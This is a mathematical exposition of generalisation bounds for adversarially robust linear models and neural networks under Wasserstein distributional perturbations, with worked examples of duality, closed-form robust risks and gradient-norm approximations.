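# Generalisation bounds for adversarially robust linear models and neural networks under Wasserstein perturbations

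## Risk, attacks and the Wasserstein ball

A generalisation bound is a guarantee about how a trained model will perform on data that played no part in its training. It holds with high probability over the random draw of the training sample, and it limits the model's average loss on new data by a quantity that depends on the sample and on the kind of model. For adversarially robust models the problem is harder, because an adversary may alter the data before the model receives them. In the theory of Wasserstein perturbations the adversary acts on the data distribution as a whole: it may shift probability from some inputs to others, provided that the total shift, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, stays within a limit. ("Wasserstein perturbation" can also mean an attack that moves pixel mass around within one image, which is a different subject.)

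The theory grew out of distributionally robust optimisation and adversarial training. Distributionally robust optimisation is a branch of operations research that looks for the decision with the best expected outcome under the worst distribution in some set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, and later authors turned to sets containing every distribution close to the observed data. Adversarial training means training a neural network on examples altered to raise its loss. Researchers developed it in response to the discovery that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it.

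### Loss and risk

An example $z=(x,y)$ consists of an input $x$, such as an image, and a label $y$. A loss function scores a model's prediction on the example, with higher values for worse predictions. We write $f(z)$ for a model's loss at $z$, so each model corresponds to a function $f$, and the set of models that training can choose from corresponds to a function class $\mathcal F$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and labels $\pm1$, a common choice is the hinge loss $f(x,y)=\max\{0,\,1-y\,\theta^\top x\}$. It is zero when the score $\theta^\top x$ has the same sign as $y$ and a magnitude of at least 1, and it grows linearly as $y\,\theta^\top x$ falls below 1.

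Let $P$ be the true distribution of examples, which nobody knows, and let $\hat P_n$ be the empirical distribution, which puts mass $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training examples. The population risk and the empirical risk of $f$ are

$$R(P,f)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[f(z)],\qquad R(\hat P_n,f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i).$$

Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk as a proxy for the population risk. Because it selects $f$ for its performance on these $n$ examples, the empirical risk of the selected $f$ tends to be lower than its population risk.

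### The Wasserstein distance

To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$, imagine carrying the mass of $P$ until it has the shape of $Q$. A coupling $\pi$ is a plan for doing this: a joint distribution of pairs $(z,z')$ in which $z$ follows $P$ and $z'$ follows $Q$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge1$ is the cost of the cheapest plan, when moving a unit of mass over a distance $d$ costs $d^p$ and the $p$-th root comes at the end:

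$$W_p(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Let $P$ put mass 0.50 on each of the points 0 and 1, and let $Q$ put 0.49 on 0 and 0.51 on 1. One plan moves 0.50 from 0 to 1 and 0.49 from 1 to 0, for a transport cost of 0.99. The optimal plan moves 0.01 from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest in place. Its cost is $0.01\times1^p=0.01$ for every $p$. Since $W_p$ is the $p$th root of this cost, $W_1=0.01$ and $W_2=0.1$.

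Other measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\hat P_n$, can define a neighbourhood of the data. This divergence is finite only for distributions that put no mass outside the sample, so an adversary limited by it can reweight the training examples but cannot add new ones. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) gives this as a reason to prefer Wasserstein balls, which include distributions on unseen inputs.

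In classification the adversary should usually not be able to turn a cat into a dog by editing the label. An infinite charge prevents it:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\begin{cases}\|x-x'\| & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'.\end{cases}$$

Any plan that relabels a positive amount of mass then has infinite cost, and no ball of finite radius contains the result. Sinha and colleagues include this infinite cost in their cost function, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the same distance. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, need a finite, continuous cost for their theorems, and for classification they suggest a fixed cost $\kappa$ per flipped label. With $\kappa=1$ and a transport budget of 0.01, the adversary can flip one label in a hundred. From here on, labels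 stay fixed unless a finite cost for flipping them is given.

The limit on the adversary can be stated as a radius $\varepsilon$, the largest allowed value of $W_p$ in units of distance, or as a transport budget $\rho=\varepsilon^p$, the same limit in units of cost. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, limit the distance. Sinha and colleagues and Le and Malick limit the cost. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, limit a distance of order 2 but define it with half the squared distance as the cost, so their $\rho$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=\sqrt2\,\rho$. These differences affect comparisons of rates across papers. When the cost is squared distance, requiring $\rho$ to be at least $1/\sqrt n$ means requiring $\varepsilon$ to be at least $n^{-1/4}$.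 At $n=10{,}000$, these minimums are $\rho=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

The robust risk of $f$ is its largest expected loss over the ball:

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)=\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}R(Q,f).$$

The population robust risk is the worst-case risk over the Wasserstein ball centred at $P$. Robust training minimises the empirical robust risk $R_{\varepsilon,p}(\hat P_n,f)$, for which the ball is centred at $\hat P_n$ instead. At $\varepsilon=0$, both reduce to the corresponding risks without an adversary.

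### Pointwise attacks and the order of the distance

Most work on adversarial examples has a simpler adversary, who may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm. The expected loss under this pointwise attack is

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}f(x',y)\Big],$$

and ordinary adversarial training tries to minimise its average over the training set. No distribution is in play beyond the original one, but the attack is in fact a Wasserstein attack with $p=\infty$. As $p$ grows, $W_p$ tends to a limit $W_\infty$, which charges a plan for its longest journey instead of an average one. (In the two-point example $W_\infty=1$, since some mass has to travel the whole way.) As Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out, $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ holds exactly when some coupling moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$, apart from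 a set of probability zero. From this follows the identity

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}R(Q,f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}f(x',y)\Big].$$

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, give a short proof. Moving every input to a worst point within its $\varepsilon$-ball produces a distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball whose expected loss equals the right-hand side, so the left-hand side is at least as large. For the reverse inequality, any $Q$ in the ball has a coupling that moves no input further than $\varepsilon$. The loss at each destination is at most the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of the starting point, and averaging over the coupling gives the result.

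The proof needs a worst point to exist and the worst-case loss to have a well-defined expectation. Khim and Loh assume that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values, like the 0–1 loss that counts errors. Pydi and Jog treat measurability more carefully, because enlarging an ordinary set by $\varepsilon$ in every direction can produce one outside the usual class of measurable sets. They find that a Lebesgue-measurable non-negative loss is enough in Euclidean space. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, drops continuity for the empirical version and shows that the $W_\infty$ robust risk lies between the pointwise risk at $\varepsilon$ and the pointwise risk at any slightly larger radius. The identity holds for the losses people use in training. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) credits Staib and Jegelka (2017) with observing that pointwise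 adversarial training is a special case of Wasserstein robustness.

For finite $p$ the ball limits only an average. If the adversary shifts training inputs $x_i$ to $x_i'$, the constraint is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i'-x_i\|^p\le\varepsilon^p.$$

With 100 examples and $p=2$, the adversary may move every input by $\varepsilon$, or move one input by $10\varepsilon$ and leave the others in place. With $p=1$, it may move that one input by $100\varepsilon$. A Wasserstein adversary may also split an example, leaving most of its mass in place and moving a fraction $m$ of the total mass a distance $\varepsilon/m^{1/p}$, which grows without bound as $m$ shrinks. An and Gao's *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* compares this adversary with one that has the same average limit but must keep each example whole. For finite $p$ above 1, piecewise smooth Lipschitz losses, and a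 radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, splitting typically raises the worst-case loss by only about $\varepsilon/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The adversary's advantage here therefore comes more from moving examples by unequal amounts than from splitting them.

By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $(\varepsilon/R)^p$ of the mass can move further than $R$. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses the case $p=1$ to relate distributional attacks to pointwise ones. If the test distribution lies within $W_1$ distance $\mu$ of the true one, the error rate on it is at most the error rate under pointwise attacks of size $R$, plus $\mu/R$. For example, a classifier that errs on 5% of inputs under pointwise attacks of size 0.1 will err on at most 7% after any distributional attack with $\mu=0.002$. The bound holds for any $R>0$, and a larger $R$ shrinks the second term but raises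 the first.

The order $p$ thus controls how unequal the attack may be, and it ranks the robust risks. Fix a coupling. The power mean $(\mathbb E[d^p])^{1/p}$ never decreases as $p$ increases, by Jensen's inequality. Taking the cheapest coupling on each side gives $W_p(P,Q)\le W_q(P,Q)$ whenever $p\le q$. Every $Q$ within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ in $W_q$ is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ in $W_p$, the ball of order $p$ contains the ball of order $q$, and a supremum over a larger set is at least as large:

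$$R_{\varepsilon,1}(P,f)\;\ge\;R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\;\ge\;R_{\varepsilon,q}(P,f)\;\ge\;R_{\varepsilon,\infty}(P,f),\qquad 1\le p\le q\le\infty.$$

At a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, any upper bound on the finite-order robust risk also covers pointwise attacks. Such a bound is conservative, because *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes the finite-order adversary as strictly stronger. This ranking can fail if the budget $\rho=\varepsilon^p$ is fixed instead. For example, the loss $f(x)=x$ on the real line has a robust risk equal to the mean plus $\varepsilon$ for every order $p$, so a budget of $\rho=0.01$ adds 0.01 to the mean at $p=1$ and 0.1 at $p=2$.

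Lee and Raginsky give a small example in which the choice of adversary changes which model training selects. Data fall uniformly on $[0,1]$, but points up to 2 are possible. A cautious model has loss 1 everywhere, while a brittle model has loss 0 below 1 and a large loss $\alpha$ from 1 upwards. Ordinary training always picks the brittle model because its loss on any sample is zero. Suppose $\alpha=100$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, and the largest of ten training points is 0.9. A pointwise adversary cannot push any training point as far as 1, so pointwise adversarial training also picks the brittle model. An adversary of order 2 can move a fraction $(0.02/0.1)^2=0.04$ of the total mass from 0.9 to 1. The brittle model's empirical robust risk is then $100\times0.04=4$, against 1 for the cautious model, so robust training picks the cautious one.

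### Three statements called generalisation bounds

In papers on this subject, three different forms of guarantee share one name. Let $\hat f$ be the model that robust training selects. Each guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample.

A clean-risk bound says that the empirical robust risk is an upper bound on the population risk without any attack:

$$R(P,f)\le R_{\varepsilon,p}(\hat P_n,f)\quad\text{for all }f\in\mathcal F.$$

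Here the ball absorbs sampling error. The bound in this form is exact, with no error term on the right-hand side. Le and Malick, and Azizian et al., prove such bounds for general classes, while An and Gao prove approximate versions with a small remainder added. The radius may shrink as the sample grows. For example, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) has a radius that falls as $n^{-1/2}$.

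An attacked-risk bound has the adversary on both sides:

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)\le R_{\varepsilon,p}(\hat P_n,f)+\text{error}\quad\text{for all }f\in\mathcal F.$$

The radius now describes a real threat at test time, such as an attacker or a change of environment, and does not shrink with $n$. The error term has to cover the sampling error that the ball covered before. Theorems by Lee and Raginsky and by Sinha and colleagues take this form, with an upper estimate of the empirical robust risk on the right-hand side. Because the population robust risk is at least the population risk, an attacked-risk bound always implies an approximate clean-risk bound, but a clean-risk bound need not imply an attacked-risk bound.

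An excess-risk bound compares the trained model with the best one available:

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,\hat f)\le\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_{\varepsilon,p}(P,f)+\text{error}.$$

The excess-risk bound follows from a two-sided version of the attacked-risk bound. Suppose the empirical and population robust risks differ by at most $e$ for every model $f$ in the class, and let $f^*$ be the model with the lowest population robust risk. The trained model $\hat f$ has population robust risk at most $e$ above its empirical robust risk. Because $\hat f$ minimises empirical robust risk, that value is no higher than the empirical robust risk of $f^*$, which is at most $e$ above the best population value. The excess risk of $\hat f$ is therefore at most $2e$. Lee and Raginsky prove a bound of this kind for Wasserstein balls, and *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023)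 treats pointwise attacks. A model can have low excess risk and still perform poorly. If the best model in the class has a robust error rate of 40%, a trained model with a rate of 41% has an excess risk of one percentage point.

The brittle model from the example above shows how much the three can differ. Its population risk is 0, and its empirical robust risk of 4 is a valid, if loose, upper bound. The true distribution has mass up to 1, so an adversary of order 2 with $\varepsilon=0.02$ can move all the mass within a distance $t$ of 1 to the point 1, where $t^3/3=\varepsilon^2$. This gives $t\approx0.106$ and a population robust risk of about 10.6, so an attacked-risk bound would need an error term of at least 6.6 on this sample. The excess risk of robust training is still zero, because it picked the cautious model, which is the best in the class under attack.

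Azizian and colleagues prove a result between the clean and attacked forms, in which the empirical robust risk at one radius bounds the population robust risk at a somewhat smaller radius, with no error term. Le and Malick use "excess risk" to mean how far the empirical robust risk can rise above the true risk, rather than how the trained model compares with competing models. Bounding this quantity guards against a needlessly pessimistic training objective.

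### Measuring the size of a function class

Every one of these statements must hold for a model that training chose after looking at the data. For a single model fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and $M$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$R(P,f)\le R(\hat P_n,f)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The inequality can fail badly for a model selected for its low empirical risk. The usual remedy is uniform convergence: show that the gap is small for all members of $\mathcal F$ at once, and it will be small for whichever one training picks. With $K$ models, allow each a failure probability of $\delta/K$, and the bound holds for all of them with $\log(K/\delta)$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$. At $n=10{,}000$, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is 0.012 for one model and 0.029 for a million. Size enters only through a logarithm.

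Linear models and neural networks form infinite classes, so we count their functions up to a tolerance. The covering number $\mathcal N(\mathcal F,u)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $\mathcal F$ lies within $u$ of one of them, where the distance between two functions is their largest difference at any $z$. If $k$ parameters range over a set of diameter $D$, and the loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in the parameters, then $\log\mathcal N(\mathcal F,u)$ is at most about $k\log(1+LD/u)$. Halving the tolerance increases this bound by at most about $k\log2$.

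A single tolerance forces a trade between a coarse cover, which approximates badly, and a fine one, which has many members. The entropy integral avoids the choice by adding up all scales:

$$\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(\mathcal F,u)}\;du.$$

The integral $\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)$ comes from an argument of Dudley's that approximates each function by a chain of finer and finer approximations. Each step in the chain adds a term to the bound in proportion to the step's length. The integrand is zero once $u is large enough for one function to cover the whole class. In the parametric case above, $\mathfrak C(\mathcal F)$ grows like $\sqrt k$, so quadrupling the number of parameters roughly doubles it. The integral is infinite for some classes. For example, the class of all functions on a $d$-dimensional cube with slope at most 1 has $\log\mathcal N$ of order $u^{-d}$,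 so the integral diverges for every $d\ge2$.

Rademacher complexity measures a class by its ability to fit noise. Attach to each training example an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and ask how well the best member of the class correlates with the signs:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i)\Big].$$

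A class with one member scores 0. A class of functions with values $\pm1$ that can match every pattern of signs scores 1. In ordinary training one can take the complexity of the score functions, before the loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by no more than the score does, the standard bound, as Khim and Loh state it, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model in the class satisfies

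$$\text{population risk}\;\le\;\text{empirical risk}+2\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_n+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For linear scores $\theta^\top x$ with $\|\theta\|_2\le B$ and $\|x_i\|_2\le r$, the complexity is at most $Br/\sqrt n$. This is because the best $\theta$ points along the random sum $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, whose expected squared length is at most $nr^2$ since the cross terms have mean zero. With $Br=5$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the complexity term is 0.10 and the confidence term is 0.04. If the training loss is 0.05, the upper bound on the population risk is therefore 0.19.

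Rademacher complexity depends only on functions' values on the sample, whereas covering numbers in the largest-difference norm depend on their values everywhere. The wider dependence seems unnecessary for ordinary training, but Lee and Raginsky prefer covering numbers for robust training because the adversary can move probability mass to places where no data fall. For example, the cautious and brittle models differ by 1 on every training point and by 99 just beyond those points.

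For pointwise attacks, the worst loss within $\varepsilon$ of an example depends only on that example, so the standard bound applies to the class of these worst-case losses. The complexity of this class is called adversarial Rademacher complexity. In a distributional attack of finite order, the adversary shares one budget across the whole sample, so the empirical robust risk is not an average of separate terms. Strong duality, an identity from optimal transport theory, rewrites it as an average with one extra number to optimise.

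## How the worst distribution reduces to a penalised loss on each example

Strong duality replaces the search for the worst distribution with $n$ smaller searches, one around each training example, and a minimisation over a single number $\lambda\ge0$. The penalised loss of a model $f$ at an example $z$ is

$$\varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{f(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p\big\},$$

and for every transport budget $\rho=\varepsilon^p>0$,

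$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(\hat P_n,f)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(z_i)\Big\}.$$

The same identity holds around the true distribution $P$, with an expectation in place of the average.

### The price of movement

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty, in units of loss, per unit of transport cost. The adversary moves an example only where the gain in loss exceeds the penalty. At $\lambda=0$ there is no penalty, and $\varphi_0$ is the largest loss anywhere. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty on long moves outweighs the gain and, for the usual training losses, $\varphi_\lambda(z)$ falls towards the ordinary loss $f(z)$. The term $\lambda\rho$ adds back the penalty for using the whole budget.

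The brittle model of the previous section, whose loss jumps from 0 to 100 at 1, illustrates the role of $\lambda$. The adversary of order 2 has budget $\rho=0.02^2=0.0004$. Moving the largest training point from 0.9 to 1 uses $0.1^2=0.01$ of the budget per unit of mass and raises the loss by 100, so the adversary breaks even at $\lambda=10{,}000$. Every training point then has penalised loss 0, and the dual objective is $10{,}000\times0.0004=4$, the value found earlier by moving mass directly. A higher $\lambda$ increases the term $\lambda\rho$, while a lower one makes the move worthwhile, and the average penalised loss then rises faster than $\lambda\rho$ falls. At $\lambda=10{,}000$, moving mass from 0.9 to 1 leaves the penalised loss unchanged, so the adversary can split the example and move only as much of it as the budget allows.

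One half of the identity takes two lines. Let $Q$ be any distribution in the ball, and let $\pi$ be a coupling with cost at most $\rho$. For any $\lambda\ge0$,

$$\mathbb E_Q[f(z')]\;\le\;\mathbb E_\pi\big[f(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p\big]+\lambda\rho\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(z_i)+\lambda\rho.$$

The first step uses the budget, and the second replaces each destination with the one that maximises the penalised loss. If no coupling attains the minimum cost, a limiting argument gives the same result. Every choice of $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on the robust risk.

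The harder half is to show that the best of these bounds is exact. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this by treating the robust risk as a function $V(\rho)$ of the budget. If two attacks with budgets $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are mixed half and half, the mixture has a transport cost of at most the average of the two budgets, and its expected loss is the average of the two losses, so $V$ is concave. A concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines that touch it from above. The touching line of slope $\lambda$ has intercept $\sup_\rho\{V(\rho)-\lambda\rho\}$, which is the most an adversary can achieve with no budget limit but a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. Without a shared budget, the adversary can treat each example separately, so the intercept is the average penalised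 loss. Minimising over $\lambda$ then selects the line that touches $V$ at the given $\rho$. The optimal multiplier is the slope there, which is the rate at which the robust risk increases with the budget.

Zhang and colleagues assume only that the loss is measurable and its mean is not $-\infty$, that the transport cost is non-negative and is zero when a point does not move, and that the supremum can be exchanged with the expectation. The last condition holds for a finite sample, since one can choose a nearly worst point for each of the $n$ examples. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, had earlier proved duality by constructing a nearly worst distribution, which also shows what the attack looks like. The formula can fail at $\rho=0$. If all the data lie at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, the ordinary risk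 is 0, but any positive budget raises the robust risk to 1.

### Closed forms for linear regression

For a linear model with weights $\theta$, the search over altered examples shrinks to a search over one number. Suppose only the features move. A change of size $t$ in $x$ alters the score $\theta^\top x$ by at most $t\|\theta\|_*$, where

$$\|\theta\|_*=\sup_{\|v\|\le1}\theta^\top v$$

is the dual norm. If the adversary's limit is on the largest coordinate of the change, its best move shifts every coordinate by the full amount in the direction of that coordinate's weight, and $\|\theta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For $\theta=(3,-1)$ it is 4. A residual $r=\theta^\top x-y$ can thus grow in magnitude to $|r|+t\|\theta\|_*$ and no further.

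Take the absolute loss $|r|$ and the $W_1$ ball first. The penalised loss is

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\big\{|r|+t\|\theta\|_*-\lambda t\big\}.$$

If $\lambda<\|\theta\|_*$, each unit of distance earns more than it costs, and the supremum is infinite. If $\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*$, staying put is optimal and the penalised loss is just $|r|$. The cheapest admissible price is $\lambda=\|\theta\|_*$, which gives

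$$R_{\varepsilon,1}(\hat P_n,f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*.$$

Robust training here is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights, whose strength is the radius. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) extends this to convex losses of the residual, where the penalty is multiplied by the largest slope of the loss, which is 1 for the absolute loss.

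Squared loss has no largest slope, and the $W_1$ adversary can exploit that. By moving a fraction $m$ of the mass a distance $\varepsilon/m$, it adds a term of $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2/m$ to the mean loss, which has no limit as $m$ shrinks. As Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show, the robust risk of squared loss is infinite for every order below 2 unless the weights are zero. At order 2 the cost grows as fast as the loss. Write $a=\|\theta\|_*$. For $\lambda>a^2$,

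$$\sup_{t\ge0}\big\{(|r|+ta)^2-\lambda t^2\big\}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-a^2}\,r^2,\qquad\text{attained at } t=\frac{a|r|}{\lambda-a^2}.$$

With $M$ for the mean squared error, the dual objective becomes $\lambda\varepsilon^2+\lambda M/(\lambda-a^2)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\lambda=a^2+a\sqrt M/\varepsilon$, and substituting this back gives

$$R_{\varepsilon,2}(\hat P_n,f)=\big(\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2.$$

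The corresponding attack moves example $i$ by $t_i=\varepsilon|r_i|/\sqrt M$. This distance is proportional to the size of the example's residual, so examples that the model fits perfectly do not move.

Under a pointwise attack every example moves by $\varepsilon$, and the robust risk is the average of $(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*)^2$. Stefansson and colleagues derive one expression that covers every order from 2 upwards:

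$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(\hat P_n,f)=\sup\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_*\big)^2:\ t_i\ge0,\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\le\varepsilon^p\Big\}.$$

The equality is exact even though the adversary in this formula keeps each example whole. Splitting an example would not help the adversary because, when $p\ge2$, the loss on an example is a concave function of the transport cost used on it. The average loss over two halves with unequal transport costs is therefore at most the loss on the whole example at the average cost.

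Consider two training examples with residuals 0 and 0.707, weights $(3,-1)$, changes limited in the largest coordinate, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The mean squared error is 0.25, its root is 0.5, and $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*=0.4$. Three attacks with this radius give different results:

| Adversary | Movement of the example with residual 0 | Movement of the example with residual 0.707 | Mean squared loss |
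|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Order 2 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.81 |
| Order 4 | 0.072 | 0.115 | 0.72 |
| Pointwise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

The attack of order 2 leaves the first example unchanged and uses its whole budget on the second, whose residual grows from 0.707 to 1.273. The mean squared residual is then $1.273^2/2 \approx 0.81$. The pointwise attack cannot transfer budget between examples, so it raises the residuals to 0.4 and 1.107, and the mean squared residual is about 0.69. The order 2 attack does more damage because the slope of the squared loss is proportional to the residual, so increasing a large residual adds more loss than increasing a small one by the same amount. When all residuals are equal, every order from 2 upwards gives the same value.

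Minimising the $W_2$ value over $\theta$ is equivalent to minimising $\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$. When the size of a change is measured by its largest coordinate, this is the square-root Lasso, a regression method that statisticians introduced because it tends to set unhelpful weights to exactly zero and its penalty can be chosen without knowing the noise level. Stefansson and colleagues also show that the best weights are all zero when the radius exceeds a threshold that depends on the data, and that with more features than examples and a small enough radius, robust training picks the weights with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the data perfectly. The threshold for a perfect fit is usually higher at order 2 than at any larger order. An adversary of order 2 adds no loss on an example with zero residual as long as other residuals remain, but once all residuals are zero the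 robust risk is $\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2$ at every order.

### What the hinge loss pays for distant examples

For linear classifiers with labels $\pm1$, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives the $W_1$ formula for both the hinge loss and the logistic loss. With $u_i=y_i\,\theta^\top x_i$ for the margin of example $i$, the formula for the hinge loss is

$$R_{\varepsilon,1}(\hat P_n,f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\,1-u_i\}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*.$$

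The second term does not depend on the margins. With $\|\theta\|_*=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ as before, suppose every training example has a margin of 11. The ordinary hinge loss is 0. A pointwise attack lowers each margin to 10.6 at worst, so the hinge loss stays at 0. The $W_1$ robust risk is still 0.4.

To approach a mean loss of 0.4, the adversary moves a small fraction $m$ of the mass a distance $0.1/m$. The margin of this mass falls by $0.4/m$. The first 10 units of the fall add no loss, and each further unit adds one unit of loss, so the mean loss is $m(0.4/m-10)=0.4-10m$. Moving 1% of the mass by 10 units gives 0.3, and moving 0.1% by 100 units gives 0.39. No single attack reaches 0.4, but the mean loss gets arbitrarily close to it as $m$ approaches zero. Kuhn and colleagues use the same construction to prove the general formula for convex losses.

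This construction requires that mass can move arbitrarily far. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that for any loss the $W_1$ robust risk is at most the risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest slope of the loss, and gives conditions for equality. One condition is that the loss keeps rising at its largest slope towards infinity in some direction, as the hinge loss does. But pixel values have a limited range. If no coordinate in the example could move by more than 5, the lowest reachable margin would be $11-20=-9$, with a loss of 10, and the budget would allow 2% of the mass to move that far. The robust risk would then be 0.2 instead of 0.4. With a limit of 2.5 it would be 0. On bounded inputs, the penalty $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$ is still an upper bound on the increase in risk, but it can be very loose for a classifier with wide margins.

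A higher order has a similar effect, because it penalises long moves more heavily. At order 2, with unbounded inputs and the same margins of 11, the break-even penalty is $\lambda=0.4$. The adversary moves 0.04% of the mass by 5 units, and the robust risk is only 0.004.

### The gradient norm as an approximation for networks

The loss of a neural network is rarely simple enough for a closed form. There is always an upper bound, since $R_{\varepsilon,p}$ is at most the empirical risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest slope of the loss over all inputs, for every order $p$. (For networks this slope can be huge, and Chu's concave certificates are one attempt at something tighter.) Much of the work on networks uses the slope at the training examples instead. For a Lipschitz loss, an order $p>1$, and $q$ defined by $1/p+1/q=1$, *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* states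 the first-order formula

$$R_{\varepsilon,p}(\hat P_n,f)=R(\hat P_n,f)+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_xf(x_i,y_i)\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon),$$

where $o(\varepsilon)$ stands for a remainder that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. The result follows from a sensitivity theorem of Bartl and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*.

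The formula comes from approximating the loss as linear near each example. If $g_i$ is the gradient norm at example $i$, moving the example a short distance $t_i$ adds about $t_ig_i$ to the loss. The adversary maximises the average of $t_ig_i$ while keeping the average of $t_i^p$ at most $\varepsilon^p$. By Hölder's inequality, the maximum is $\varepsilon$ times the expression in brackets, and the best moves are proportional to $g_i^{\,q-1}$. Suppose two examples have gradient norms 1 and 7, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. A pointwise attack has $q=1$, so the average is the plain mean, 4, and the loss rises by about 0.4. For order 2, the average is the root mean square, 5, and the loss rises by about 0.5, with moves of 0.02 and 0.14.

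These moves also provide a practical attack. With a pointwise limit on the largest coordinate, the attack shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks on image classifiers. For finite orders, *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* turns the same expression into a distributional attack. An attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible should not perturb images that the network already misclassifies, but the usual cross-entropy loss often has its largest gradients on those images. The attack therefore uses a modified loss that is constant on misclassified images.

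Bartl and colleagues prove that, for small $\varepsilon$, the best achievable robust risk (the minimum over all models) rises at a rate equal to the gradient term of a model that minimises the ordinary risk. If several models tie for the lowest ordinary risk, the one with the smallest gradient term sets the rate. To first order, robust training therefore gains nothing over choosing that model, and any further benefit has to come from the remainder.

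That remainder is also the reason why the formula is not an upper bound. In the squared-loss example we can compute it exactly, since

$$\big(\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2=M+2\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*\sqrt M+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2.$$

The first two terms are the first-order formula and give $0.25+0.40=0.65$, which is 0.16 below the robust risk of 0.81. If the loss is convex in the inputs, the formula is always a lower bound on the robust risk. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so the perturbations used to derive the formula raise the loss by at least as much as the formula predicts. A network's loss is generally not convex in its inputs, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the robust risk.

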